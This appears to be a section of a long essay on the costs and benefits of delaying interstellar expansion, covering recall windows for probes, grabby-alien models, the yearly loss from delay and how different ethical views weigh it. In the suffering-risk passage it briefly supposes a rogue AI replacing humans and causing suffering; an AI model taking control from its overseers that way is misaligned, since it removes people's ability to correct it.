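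An agreement to stay inside the solar system would rule out collecting fuel from other stars. That shouldn't matter much to a growth-oriented party, because the solar system has plenty. Sandberg calculates that its mass, if fully converted into energy, could send thousands of tonnes to every star in the reachable universe at 96 per cent of light speed.

### When a later ship arrives first

In A. E. van Vogt's story "Far Centaurus" (1944), a crew travels for 500 years to Alpha Centauri and finds that people who left later have already settled there. *Interstellar Travel* (Kennedy, 2006) calls this problem the incentive trap. As long as ships keep improving, every crew can expect a later one to overtake it, so a civilisation may keep putting off departure.

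Kennedy's "wait calculation" finds the best time to leave. Suppose a trip would take τ years with today's ships, and the speed of ships grows by a fraction r each year. Someone who waits t years before leaving arrives after

t + τ/(1 + r)ᵗ years.

Each year of waiting delays the launch by a year but shortens the trip by roughly r times its current length. Waiting therefore brings the arrival date forward as long as the trip would take more than about 1/r years, which is about 72 years at Kennedy's growth rate of r = 1.4 per cent.

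Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result that a traveller to a star six light years away should leave in about 635 years, when the trip would take 145. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) gives a total of 712 years of waiting and travel for the same case, instead of 780, which implies a shorter trip but almost the same departure date.

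Heller thinks speeds have grown much faster than Kennedy assumed. The top speed of vehicles rose by an average of 4.7 per cent a year from the steam locomotive of 1804, which moved at about walking pace, to the Voyager 1 spacecraft, which travels at 17 kilometres a second. If that growth continued, waiting for a faster ship would no longer bring an earlier arrival once the trip took less than about 22 years. For Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light years away, that means a ship travelling at about 20 per cent of light speed. The best launch speed rises with distance and approaches the speed of light for faraway targets.

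For intergalactic trips, small improvements in speed justify long waits. Sandberg notes that a ship with speed v₂ overtakes an earlier one with speed v₁ on a trip of length L if it leaves less than L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) later. For a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away, a probe travelling at 99 per cent of light speed could leave up to about 26,000 years after one travelling at 98 per cent and still arrive first.

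*Relativistic Colonization*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes probes that copy themselves during the flight and arrive all over a galaxy at once, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's probe has to land, build a factory and send out a second generation. The essay argues that the probes that copy themselves in flight could leave ten thousand years later and still finish settling the galaxy first.

Delay loses nothing, and may even bring a gain, for as long as such improvements continue. Starting from Voyager's speed, ships would approach the speed of light in about two centuries at Heller's growth rate and in about seven at Kennedy's. Heller doesn't claim that the trend will continue, and a civilisation might reach a technical ceiling much earlier. Once speeds level off, each year of waiting loses the usual one part in five billion. In a passage that Centauri Dreams reproduces, Kennedy calls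 it irrational to keep waiting past the best departure date in the hope of a breakthrough.

A growth-oriented party that was already waiting for better engines gives up nothing by promising to wait, so its promise is worth little in a bargain. But the promise does restrain anyone who would otherwise have launched early. Sandberg explains why some might. In an open race between two groups from the same civilisation, once their technology has matured, the one with more resources wins, so the weaker group has a reason to leave early and in secret.

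### How long a signal can still catch a probe

A probe that travels slower than light may still be controllable after launch, because a signal sent later may reach the destination first. The recall window is the period after launch when such a signal can still be sent in time.

Suppose a probe leaves at a fraction f of the speed of light, and a signal follows T years later. After t years the probe has travelled f × t light years and the signal t − T. They meet when these distances are equal, so

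t = T/(1 − f).

By then the probe is fT/(1 − f) light years from home. If its target is d light years away, the signal catches it before arrival only if

T < d(1/f − 1).

The right-hand side is the probe's travel time, d/f years, minus light's travel time, d years. For example, if a probe leaves for a star 100 light years away at half the speed of light, a signal sent 50 years later catches it halfway there, 100 years after launch. A signal sent more than 100 years after launch won't catch the probe before it reaches the star.

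| Destination | Window at 50% of light speed | Window at 80% | Window at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri, 4.3 light years | 4.3 years | 13 months | 16 days |
| A star 100 light years away | 100 years | 25 years | 1 year |
| Andromeda, 2.5 million light years | 2.5 million years | 625,000 years | 25,000 years |

Recall windows are longest for the most distant targets, which make up most of what an expansion could reach. For probes that hold 99 per cent of light speed, more than half of the reachable galaxies have windows of over 100 million years. For the nearest stars, the window is a few weeks. A settlement there could launch its own probes, so recalling the distant probes would achieve little unless somebody had also stopped the nearby ones.

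A slower probe has a longer recall window but a shorter reach. Whatever the probe's speed, people at home can stop a settlement until the date of arrival minus the time light takes to get there. A probe that leaves for Andromeda today at half the speed of light arrives in 5 million years, and the last signal that could stop it leaves home in 2.5 million years. A probe at 99 per cent of light speed could leave 2.47 million years from now, arrive on the same day and have the same final date for recall. Launching a faster probe later therefore gives people at home just as long to decide, without sacrificing reach and with far less risk, because nothing is launched in the meantime.

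Crewed ships may be especially hard to recall. Heyl considers a ship that accelerates at one g, which would feel like normal gravity to its passengers, and then brakes at the same rate. A message from Earth can reach the ship on its way out only if it is sent within about two years of launch, however far the ship is going. Passengers would have a strong reason to travel this way, because their clocks slow down as they approach the speed of light. Kwan, Lewis and James (2009) report in *The Adventures of the Rocketeer* that a traveller who accelerates to 99 per cent of light speed and then coasts covers about 680 light years in a century of their own time, while one who keeps accelerating can cover about 15 billion.

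### What recall requires

A recall signal has to arrive within the recall window, and the probe has to be able to receive it. Armstrong and Sandberg's design makes reception difficult because the probe is inert during the flight and folds itself into a cross-section of one square centimetre to avoid dust. The number of probes needed to get one through grows exponentially with this area. On their figures, the longest trips at 99 per cent of light speed require about 31 probes per galaxy. If each probe kept ten square centimetres exposed for an antenna, the number would rise to hundreds of trillions.

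Better shielding might solve this, or the probe could unfold its antenna after braking and listen before building anything. By then, any message sent within the recall window would have passed the probe or be arriving, so someone would have to keep repeating it.

The probe and all its copies must also obey the message. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) warns that harmless scouts could begin to produce destructive offspring as copying errors build up. Accurate copying of a probe's instructions can prevent this buildup, according to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025). Armstrong and Sandberg's plan also leaves less room for errors to build up, because each galaxy gets its own probe directly from home and two or three generations of copying are enough to reach nearly every star.

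Even if the probes replicate for only a few generations, reaching at least 10²¹ stars takes so many copies that an error occurring once in 10²⁰ copies would produce about ten probes that don't follow their instructions. Ordinary error checking can be far more reliable, since a 128-bit checksum misses a random error only about once in 10³⁸ cases. A mistake in the original design is the more serious danger, because every copy would inherit it and checksums would not detect it.

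A recall also has to stop almost every probe. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* points out that an expansion continues as long as probes copy themselves faster than they fail. If a signal disables 99 per cent of them but the rest can still multiply, they make up the loss in seven doublings. According to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe*, Carl Sagan and William Newman thought this kind of spread so dangerous to everyone, including the builders, that sensible civilisations would never build such machines.

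Recalling even a perfectly obedient probe is no longer useful once it has created a settlement. The signal would then reach inhabitants with interests of their own, who might refuse to shut down their world, and a suffering-focused party might have moral objections to forcing them. Recall also wouldn't work if the probe had seeded microbes, which can't receive orders.

Recall also requires that someone at home still exists and still has the authority to send the signal. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) notes that interstellar missions need forms of government that last for generations. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that effective government across a settled galaxy would be extremely difficult, with perhaps hundreds of thousands of independent actors. This difficulty is a reason to agree on rules before anyone leaves.

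People who want to escape won't build a probe that responds to a recall signal. Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, argue that a spacefaring group could escape its pursuers fairly easily by leaving at a large fraction of the speed of light. The pursuers could send a faster interceptor, and Sandberg's formula for overtaking ships gives how long they could wait before launching it. If the fugitives head for Andromeda at 99 per cent of light speed, an interceptor at 99.9 per cent can get there first if it leaves within about 23,000 years of their departure. If they head for Alpha Centauri, it must leave within two weeks.

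Launching is therefore much harder to reverse than waiting. A civilisation that regrets waiting can launch the next day and will have lost almost nothing, but one that regrets launching has to hope that the probes' receivers work, that the probes have copied themselves accurately, and that their destinations are empty. This difference will also affect how the two sides bargain.

### Stars claimed and left empty

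The parties could instead send probes that claim distant stars and create no minds there until they have permission. Armstrong and Sandberg make a similar suggestion, that a civilisation worried about fugitives might put "police probes" across most of the reachable universe, even if it had no wish to use that territory. The probes would sit unobtrusively and prevent unauthorised changes, perhaps indefinitely. Few generations of copying would separate the probes from home, so a single decision-maker could set their instructions and make those instructions impossible to change.

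A suffering-focused party might like the part of this plan in which probes prevent unauthorised changes, because they could stop others from seeding planets or founding colonies, which an ordinary promise to wait would not do. But the party would need to be convinced that the probes' AI couldn't suffer, since there would be billions of copies.

The growth-oriented side would at first lose only the starlight emitted during the wait. Whether it kept the distant galaxies in the long run would depend on how the probes learned that the wait was over.

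If the delay had a fixed term, each probe could time it with a clock and would need no further contact with home, so the recession of its galaxy wouldn't matter. But once a probe could no longer receive signals, nobody could extend its wait, even if people at home discovered a terrible problem.

With a conditional delay, the probe would wait for a signal that the agreed test had been met. A signal sent within the recall window would arrive before the probe, which could then start work on arrival. If the probe travelled at 99 per cent of light speed, the parties could debate for 25,000 years without delaying the use of Andromeda. For the most distant galaxies, they would have about 165 million years. After that, some of the galaxies they had claimed would have receded too far for any signal to reach them, so the probes there would never start work.

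The two sides would disagree about what a probe should do if home fell silent. A growth-oriented party would want it to go ahead with expansion after some time, because otherwise the probes would stay idle forever if civilisation on Earth had died out. A suffering-focused party would want it to stay idle, because silence is no evidence that anyone has found a way to guarantee welfare. The choice matters a great deal if the main danger of waiting is that civilisation destroys itself. If probes went ahead after a long silence, the growth-oriented side would have much less to lose from that danger, but the suffering-focused side would get the unsupervised expansion it feared.

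Neither side could check most of the probes. Ord points out that a traveller who goes more than half the radius of the affectable universe can never return or get a signal home. Seven eighths of the affectable universe lies beyond that distance, and the agreement there would depend entirely on instructions written before launch.

Claiming the stars first carries a large risk for a small saving. Over a wait of ten thousand years, it would save the growth-oriented side about two parts in a million of what it could reach, but the suffering-focused side would have to accept the chance that a design fault, a forged signal or a stolen code started the expansion early. Unless that chance were below about two in a million, a later launch would be better for the two sides together. Claiming the stars first becomes more attractive if the wait is many millions of years, or if another civilisation might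 take them in the meantime.

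## Models with rival civilisations

The figures so far are calculated as if no other civilisation claims stars during the delay. If others are expanding too, a late starter would lose territory to them as well as to the expansion of space, and the loss to rivals could be larger.

Nobody has observed another civilisation, so the estimates come from simple models. In all of them, expanding civilisations appear at random places and times. Each one spreads in every direction at the same fraction of the speed of light and keeps whatever it reaches first.

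### Olson's expanding spheres

Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, borrowed the mathematics that physicists use for bubbles growing in a substance that is changing phase. The share of space still unclaimed at time t is

g(t) = exp[−∫ A(t′) V(t′, t) dt′].

A is the number of expanding civilisations that appear per unit of volume and time, and V is the volume that one starting at time t′ would fill by time t. The integral is the average number of civilisations that have had time to reach a given point. If this average is 2, the chance that none has arrived is e⁻², or about 14 per cent.

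Olson makes the appearance rate A proportional to the number of Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old, assuming that intelligence takes about as long to evolve elsewhere as it did here. This determines how A changes over time but not how high it is. In his default case, which he chose for convenience, civilisations spread at half the speed of light, and one appears every billion years in each cube of space about 4.6 billion light years on a side. Civilisations would then have already claimed about 88 per cent of the universe. One starting today would end up with about 300 times the volume of the Virgo Supercluster, which is still a tiny part of the affectable universe. One that started very early would get several hundred times more. If "very early" means about six billion years ago, each year of delay reduces the final volume by roughly one part in a billion on average.

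In the later paper *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, Olson (2015) tried to use the date of our own arrival to estimate how often expanders appear. Without expanders, civilisations at our stage would appear on average 15 to 17 billion years after the Big Bang, which would make us, at 13.75 billion, slightly early. Expanders prevent later arrivals, because no civilisation like ours can arise in space they already fill. The more common they are, the earlier the average date and the later we look by comparison. Olson searched for the rates that would make our date average, or one or two standard deviations late.

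A typical estimate was one new expanding civilisation every billion years within a sphere five billion light years in radius, a region with perhaps a hundred million large galaxies. Their home galaxies would then be several billion light years apart, though the nearest one we could see might be closer. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, suggests looking about a billion light years away, and a review, *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), gives the same order of distance. If civilisations spread at 90 per cent of light speed, we would probably see none, because the light from their expansion would reach us only shortly before they did.

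### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, call such civilisations "grabby". They fit each of their model's three inputs to something we can observe.

The first input is the number of "hard steps" in evolution, meaning steps so unlikely that each would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If life needs n of them, the chance of completing them all by time T grows as Tⁿ. On the rare planets that succeed, the steps tend to divide the habitable window into n + 1 roughly equal intervals, the last of which is the time left over. Earth's window is about 5.4 billion years, with about 1.1 billion left, which implies roughly five intervals and so about four steps. Using the 0.4 billion years before life first appeared as the interval instead gives about 12 steps. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a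 cautious middle value.

Because a high power of T makes late arrivals far more common than early ones, and most stars will outlive the Sun, more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today on most of the paper's assumptions. The paper explains our early date by proposing a deadline. Grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so anyone who finds it empty must have arrived before then. The paper estimates the second input, the overall birth rate, by treating our date as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin.

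The third input is how fast civilisations expand. Slowly expanding ones would appear as patches in the sky much larger than the full moon. We see none, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations spread at more than half the speed of light.

With these inputs, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues use, the civilisations are spaced roughly 0.4 to 2.5 billion light years apart. If our descendants expand, they should meet a neighbour in 200 million to 2 billion years.

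### The loss from a year's delay

Ord, in a formula that he describes as off the cuff, puts the loss from a year's delay at about

3f/D

of the resources a civilisation could otherwise have reached. Here f is the speed of expansion as a fraction of light speed, and D is the average distance between civilisations in light years.

To derive the formula, suppose that rivals surround us at distance D. If everybody starts expanding at once, each border forms at D/2. If we start a year late, our rivals have come f light years closer by then, and the two sides split the remaining gap equally, so the border forms f/2 light years nearer to us. This reduces our radius by the fraction f/D and our volume by about 3f/D.

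If D is one billion light years and f is close to 1, a year's delay loses about one part in 300 million, which is about 17 times the share lost in an empty universe.

| Length of delay | Loss with rivals a billion light years apart | Loss in an empty universe |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.003% | 0.0002% |
| 1 million years | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | about 27% | about 2% |

(For the longest delay, simply multiplying the yearly loss would give 30 per cent. The table allows for the region shrinking as the wait goes on.)

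A growth-oriented party should therefore be much warier of a wait of 100 million years if it expects rivals. Ten thousand years is still cheap. For a delay that short to lose even 1 per cent, rivals would have to be within about three million light years, hardly farther than Andromeda. But anyone that close who had set out more than a few million years ago would be here by now. We would need neighbours who reached the same stage as us at almost exactly the same moment in cosmic history. (Rival human factions would do so, but theirs is a different kind of race.)

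Rivals strengthen the case for claiming stars first and leaving them empty. With D at a billion light years, sending the probes ten thousand years earlier would save 30 parts in a million of what a civilisation could reach, instead of two. The parties could tolerate a correspondingly higher risk that the probes start an expansion by mistake.

Ord's formula can understate the danger of delay because it assumes that all civilisations start expanding at the same time. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2017) calculates where the border between two civilisations falls when one starts earlier. If both start at once and a single rival is a billion light years away, his equations give a loss of about one part in 900 million for a year's delay. This is a third of Ord's figure, because the civilisation has a rival on only one side. If the rival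 started earlier, the loss depends on the distance to its frontier, which may be far shorter than the distance to its home.

Suppose astronomers saw a civilisation three billion light years away just beginning to spread at 99 per cent of light speed. By now its frontier would be only about 30 million light years from us. On Olson's equations, we could get less than 1 per cent of what we could have had without it, and each year of delay would lose about one part in 30 million of that share. A wait of ten thousand years would lose only about 0.03 per cent of the share, and a wait of a million years about 3 per cent.

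The bad cases are similar in simulations by Hanson and colleagues, where the unluckiest 1 per cent of civilisations first meet another within 19 million years of starting out in one scenario and within 6 million in another. Both periods are far longer than any delay people are likely to negotiate.

Rivals should also worry a total utilitarian less than the factor of 17 suggests for another reason: they raise the relative loss from delay but greatly reduce the absolute loss. With rivals a billion light years apart, a civilisation gets a region about half a billion light years in radius, roughly one 36,000th of the affectable universe. On Ord's count that region holds about 490,000 galaxies, and losing one part in 300 million of them each year means losing one galaxy every 700 years. In an empty universe the loss is three galaxies a year. For someone who thinks the two cases equally likely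 and values every galaxy equally, nearly all the expected value lies in the empty case, so her overall loss from a year's delay stays at about one part in five billion.

### How far to trust the spacing

The spacing estimates rest on a single observed civilisation, our own. Hanson and colleagues think they can estimate each of their inputs to within about a factor of four, but only if grabby civilisations exist and our date is typical of theirs. Our date is weak evidence for that assumption. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) starts by assuming that the rate at which civilisations like ours appear could lie anywhere across 110 orders of magnitude, each equally plausible before further evidence. At the low end of that range, the affectable universe contains no other civilisations. Ord thinks we are probably alone in it.

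Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) also dispute the hard steps, proposing in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there may have been none. They suggest that humans appeared when they did because Earth's surface only gradually became habitable for successive kinds of life. The astronomer David Kipping raises a similar objection in a video, which Hanson answers in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*. Kipping adds that if planets around long-lived red dwarfs are uninhabitable, aliens aren't needed to explain why we appeared so early. Hanson and colleagues reply in their paper that this explanation requires ruling out red dwarfs almost entirely, although life on ocean worlds, for example, might avoid most of the problems people raise about such stars.

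Kipping's remaining complaint is that the model assumes speeds close to that of light. But even a large error in speed could leave the estimated yearly loss from delay about right. In Hanson's model, halving the speed also halves the distance between civilisations, so f/D stays the same. The same holds in Olson's model for a universe that is equally full.

Dropping the hard steps makes more difference. Kipping (2026) assumes in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* that expanders appear at a constant rate from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. Half the universe would be full today if one galaxy in a billion had ever produced an expander spreading at nearly the speed of light, or one in a million at a tenth of that speed. Given his density of galaxies, expanders would start about 15 billion light years apart in the fast case and 1.5 billion in the slow one. Ord's formula then gives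 one part in five billion in both cases, the same as in an empty universe, though this is too low because many of these rivals would have had billions of years' head start. Hanson's civilisations are closer together because hard steps concentrate their births in recent times, which leaves them less time to spread, so it takes more of them to fill the same space.

In Kipping's model, a half-full universe also depends sensitively on how often expanders appear. If they appeared ten times as often, only a thousandth of space would remain free, and if they appeared a tenth as often, they would have filled about 7 per cent. Because we know so little about the rate, it would take some luck for it to fall between these extremes. Some of the anthropic arguments Kipping discusses, which reason from the fact that we exist to observe anything, favour this middle range, but he grants that nobody has settled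 which argument is right.

Galaxies that go to rival civilisations aren't necessarily wasted. A total utilitarian counts an alien's happiness as much as a human's, so she loses the difference between the value we would have created in a galaxy and the value the aliens will create there. If aliens would create 80 per cent as much value as we would, the loss falls from one part in 300 million to one part in 1.7 billion. If they would fill their galaxies with misery, she loses more than the full value we would have created there. For people who want humanity in particular to flourish, or who want backups against extinction, thriving aliens would do little to offset the loss.

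### Would human expansion pre-empt something worse?

People with suffering-focused values may want a galaxy to stay empty, because an empty galaxy contains no suffering. But aliens may settle it if humans don't. If those aliens would treat the beings they create worse than humans would, humans might reduce suffering by settling the galaxy first.

Tomasik calculates how likely alien colonisation of our region would have to be for human expansion to reduce expected suffering. He supposes that colonisation by aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering, and that colonisation by humans who kept their present values would cause 0.5. Human expansion then reduces expected suffering if the probability P that aliens would otherwise come is above 50 per cent. But competition could erode humans' compassion, or a rogue AI could replace them, and he assumes that either outcome would cause 1 unit of suffering,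 the same as alien colonisation. If the probability Q of such an outcome is 50 per cent, human expansion causes 0.75 units on average, so P must exceed 75 per cent.

He finds it hard to be that confident about aliens, given how little we know about why the sky looks empty. The threshold depends heavily on his inputs, though. Writing h for the harm that compassionate humans would do, as a share of the harm aliens would do, his condition becomes

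1 − P < (1 − Q)(1 − h).

The chance that space would otherwise stay empty must be less than the chance that humans keep control times the share of harm they would then avoid.

| Harm from compassionate humans (aliens = 1) | Chance that they lose control | P must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 or more | any | impossible |

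Tomasik has no firm basis for the value of h. He thinks humans are probably kinder than the average civilisation, partly because they seem far more empathetic than the average animal. But he admits that we are bound to approve of the morals we grew up with. Humans might also cause more suffering than aliens, because they would tend to simulate minds like their own, which are more likely to be able to suffer. In that case no value of P would justify expanding.

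He also varies the harm done by a rogue AI, assuming that aliens are as likely as we are to lose control to one. P would have to exceed 50 per cent even if such an AI caused no suffering, and about 92 per cent if it caused five times as much suffering as ordinary aliens. The second threshold is higher because human expansion would then carry a large risk that, if humans didn't expand, would arise only if aliens came.

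Tomasik's calculation treats the same amount of space as being at stake whether or not aliens exist, but the models above suggest that less is at stake if they do. If rivals are a billion light years apart, human expansion keeps them out of only 1/36,000 of the region that humans would fill in an empty universe. On Tomasik's inputs, expansion avoids 0.25 units of suffering wherever it displaces aliens and adds 0.75 wherever it doesn't. A suffering-focused party would therefore favour expansion on these grounds only if it thought a crowded universe about 100,000 times as likely as an empty one. Tomasik's original threshold still holds if aliens would arrive so late that humans could take nearly all the space first, which is possible if most civilisations have yet to appear.

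Tomasik compares expanding with never expanding, whereas a delay would leave very little territory to rival civilisations. If rivals are a billion light years apart, a wait of ten thousand years gives them 0.003 per cent of what humans could have reached. On his inputs, this would raise total suffering by about one part in 100,000 of the suffering that human expansion would cause. A suffering-focused party would still benefit from the delay if people learned enough during it to reduce suffering in the rest of their territory by more than that amount.

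## Ethical argument: which growth-oriented values find delay cheap

If waiting a year puts three galaxies out of reach, a total utilitarian loses three galaxies' worth of good lives. An investor who hoped to profit from expansion loses a year's return on the whole venture, and someone who only wanted a few backups in case Earth fails may lose nothing. All three can accept the same cosmology and still want very different compensation for waiting.

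Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, offers a way to compare them. He draws the value of human civilisation at each moment as a curve over time, so that the value of the whole future is the area under the curve. A delay slides the curve to the right. If humanity will end on a fixed date, for instance when the last stars burn out, a year's delay adds a year at today's level and cuts a year off the end. The loss is therefore

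(value per year at the end) − (value per year now).

If humanity will eventually bring about its own end, delaying expansion may postpone that end too. A one-year delay would then add an early year without removing any later ones.

Nobody knows which kind of ending to expect. But Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, notes that if the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, a 10 per cent chance of a fixed end date is enough to make progress better sooner than later. For someone who thinks a settled cosmos would be worth a billion times as much per year as Earth is now, a chance of one in a billion is enough. So a growth-oriented party will nearly always lose something by waiting, and has to ask how large a share. (Ord's curve moves all of human progress at once. The proposed trade would hold back only expansion, while medicine, art and towns on Mars carried on, so the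 loss is somewhat smaller than his formula implies.)

### Every galaxy counts the same

Some total utilitarians don't care when good lives happen and think twice as many galaxies would be exactly twice as good. On this view, each year of delay makes the future one part in five billion less valuable, because that is the fraction of reachable galaxies lost.

Ord argues that a tiny improvement would make up for such a small loss. A year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of ever launching, or the quality of what people do in each galaxy, by one part in five billion. For spacecraft speed, an improvement of one part in 15 billion is enough because of the cube law.

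The largest gains could come from improving the quality of the future. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks that if humanity survives this century, we should expect a future less than a tenth as good as the best feasible one. On his illustrative numbers, raising that figure from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be as good as removing a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. By Ord's table of losses, it would also justify a delay of roughly a billion years, and an improvement from 10 to 10.01 per cent would justify five million. MacAskill is much less sure that anybody knows how to make such improvements.

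But by the same arithmetic, the loss from a year's delay doubles if civilisation gets worse by one part in five billion during that year. A growth-oriented party should worry in particular about who will be in charge when the wait ends. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that star systems may be so much easier to defend than to attack that the first division of space could last indefinitely, with each group's values fixed in the territory it first acquires. The paper suggests a temporary ban on settlement as one way to get a better division. But if growth-oriented people's share of power falls from 50 to 49 per cent during the wait, and territory is divided in proportion to power, they lose 2 per cent of what they could have had, as much as they would lose to the expansion of space in 100 million years.

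### Values that level off

Many people would like a bigger civilisation but don't think a second galaxy would add as much value as the first. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, on Earth or beyond it, who are wonderfully happy, live in peace and cause very little suffering to other beings. The common-sense view is that it would be wrong to give this up for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something better, however good the better outcome is. Someone who holds that view probably thinks that value has a ceiling, and that humanity could get fairly close to it without leaving the solar system.

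For such a person, the loss from delay nearly vanishes. As an illustration, let the value of a future containing an amount x of good living be

x/(x + k),

which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. Choose k so that one well-settled galaxy gets halfway to the ceiling. With almost 20 billion galaxies within reach, a year's delay then reduces the value of the future by about one part in 10²⁰. Even a billion-year wait would make no difference that anyone could care about.

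The ceiling might apply to the value of the whole universe, not just to what humans add. If countless happy aliens already exist, humans can change the total only slightly, and over such a small range the value curve is almost a straight line. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that someone who believes in a ceiling should then behave much like someone who doesn't. The paper counts this against such theories, because it seems absurd that distant aliens should affect what we ought to do today. This hardly matters for the loss from delay, which would go back up to one part in five billion at most.

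It matters more whether badness also has a limit. A hell ten times the size seems roughly ten times as bad, even though a utopia ten times the size may not seem ten times as good. If one of the roughly 10²² reachable star systems is enough to get near the limit on good, while misery keeps adding up across all of them, then even a minuscule chance of a cosmos filled with misery outweighs everything good that humans could achieve. People who accept this may join those with suffering-focused values in bargaining for delay.

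### Values that discount the future

Economists often give a benefit less weight the later it comes. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, waiting a century loses about 63 per cent of the value of expansion. At 0.1 per cent, the same loss takes a thousand years, and waiting ten thousand years loses 99.995 per cent. Someone who discounts this way can ignore the receding galaxies, because a discount of 1 per cent a year is 50 million times as large as the cosmological loss.

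She also gives little weight to most of the cosmos. Suppose that settlers spread at the speed of light through evenly scattered stars, and that each star yields the same value every year once they reach it. The yearly value t years after launch grows as t³, but her 1 per cent discount rate multiplies it by e^(−0.01t). About 99 per cent of the discounted total then comes in the first thousand years, from stars less than a thousand light years away. She would object strongly to a delay that covered those stars, but she would lose almost nothing if the agreement let her settle them immediately and postponed everything else. The postponed part contains nearly all the stars that worry a suffering-focused party, though that party would still have to stop the nearby settlements from launching probes of their own.

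Ord, like most moral philosophers, rejects discounting value merely because it comes later. He distinguishes this from discounting money. A dollar today is worth more than a dollar in fifty years because its owner can invest it, and because people in fifty years will probably be richer and need it less. Neither reason makes a happy life in the year 3000 less valuable than one now. Some people may simply prefer good things to come sooner, but in the experiments Ord cites, participants were roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits went to others. In his essay on progress, he calls an argument for speed that depends on discounting value an argument from impatience.

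People who are unsure which discount rate to use should lean towards patience. Suppose someone gives equal credence to a rate of 1 per cent and a rate of zero. After a thousand years, the 1 per cent rate adds almost nothing to the average weight she gives the future, while the zero rate still counts in full, so her effective rate falls towards zero. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, in general, the long-run rate falls towards the lowest one she considers plausible. If a life today counts equally on both views, almost everything she could gain from distant galaxies lies on the zero-rate view, where the loss from delay is tiny. *Beyond Existential Risk* warns, though, that such comparisons tend to give all the influence to whichever theory has the highest stakes. She might prefer to give the 1 per cent view a fixed share of the decision, which would probably go towards reaching the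 nearest stars.

An investor discounts for ordinary financial reasons. The researcher Carl Shulman has estimated that interstellar missions could pay for themselves even at current interest rates. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would reach a nearby star within decades, build solar collectors, and send home scientific results, designs or entertainment by radio. Over the star's lifetime, it could collect about 10²⁵ times the energy used for the trip. At a hundredth of the speed of light, the journey would take centuries, and the investor would need a low interest rate or very fast construction on arrival to make a profit.

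At 3 per cent interest, waiting an extra century would destroy about 95 per cent of such a mission's present value. But an investor may still prefer not to launch early, because building at home could earn more at first. Shulman suggests that a robotic economy in the solar system might initially double its equipment every few months. The mission also makes money for people at home only if the settlers send back what they produce. If the settlers keep it, people at home have no commercial reason to launch and lose no money by waiting.

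### People who would die waiting

Some people care only about those who already exist or will exist anyway. For them an empty galaxy is no loss in itself, because the people who might have lived there will never exist. Bostrom considered this view in the same 2003 argument in which he weighed a percentage point of safety against ten million years of delay. If nobody alive today will live long enough to enjoy the resources of space, the view gives little reason to hurry. But if medicine might keep some people alive today living that long, everyone who dies in the meantime misses an enormous benefit. He concluded that a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, but that someone who cares about existing people has to balance the two.

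Bostrom has since worked out that balance for a different technology in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks how long people should wait before launching an AI that might cure ageing or might kill everyone. He assumes that people today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Because they could gain so much and about 170,000 people die every day, the best delay in most of his cases is a few years or none. A long delay is best mainly when the danger is very high at first and safety improves slowly. People also lose much less by waiting if they stop ageing beforehand. In the online discussion of the paper, someone replying to a critic grants that concern for existing people alone may not be the correct view, but defends it as one part of a fuller one.

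Bostrom's death rates can also be used to estimate how many people alive today would die while expansion was delayed. Even if everyone could expect to live another 1,400 years, about 7 per cent would die during a 100-year delay. Fewer than one in a thousand would survive a delay of ten thousand years.

That would be prohibitive only if existing people needed other stars, and most of them don't. Curing ageing doesn't require settling another star system. If people collected all the Sun's light and shared it equally, each person now alive would have thousands of times as much power as the whole of humanity uses today. Bostrom allowed in 2003 that advanced technology might keep turning extra resources into longer lives and greater minds, and a few people may want galaxies for their own sake. Everyone else who thinks only of existing people could accept a long delay, provided that the agreement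 didn't hold back medicine or the use of the solar system.

### The danger of staying at home

All these parties also have to count the danger of waiting. If expansion would have made people safer, each year without it costs

1/5,000,000,000 + (yearly risk without expansion − yearly risk with it).

The risk here is of a catastrophe or permanent stagnation that would end any chance of expanding later. In the earlier example, where this risk is one in a million a year, the second term is roughly 5,000 times the first.

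A one-in-a-million yearly risk of extinction is close to the upper limit for natural disasters. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates that limit from how long humans have already lasted. A species that faced a high yearly risk would be unlikely to survive for 200,000 years, as *Homo sapiens* has. That record makes a natural risk above one in 87,000 a year unlikely, and the longer record of the genus *Homo* lowers the figure to one in 870,000. The true risk may be far below either number.

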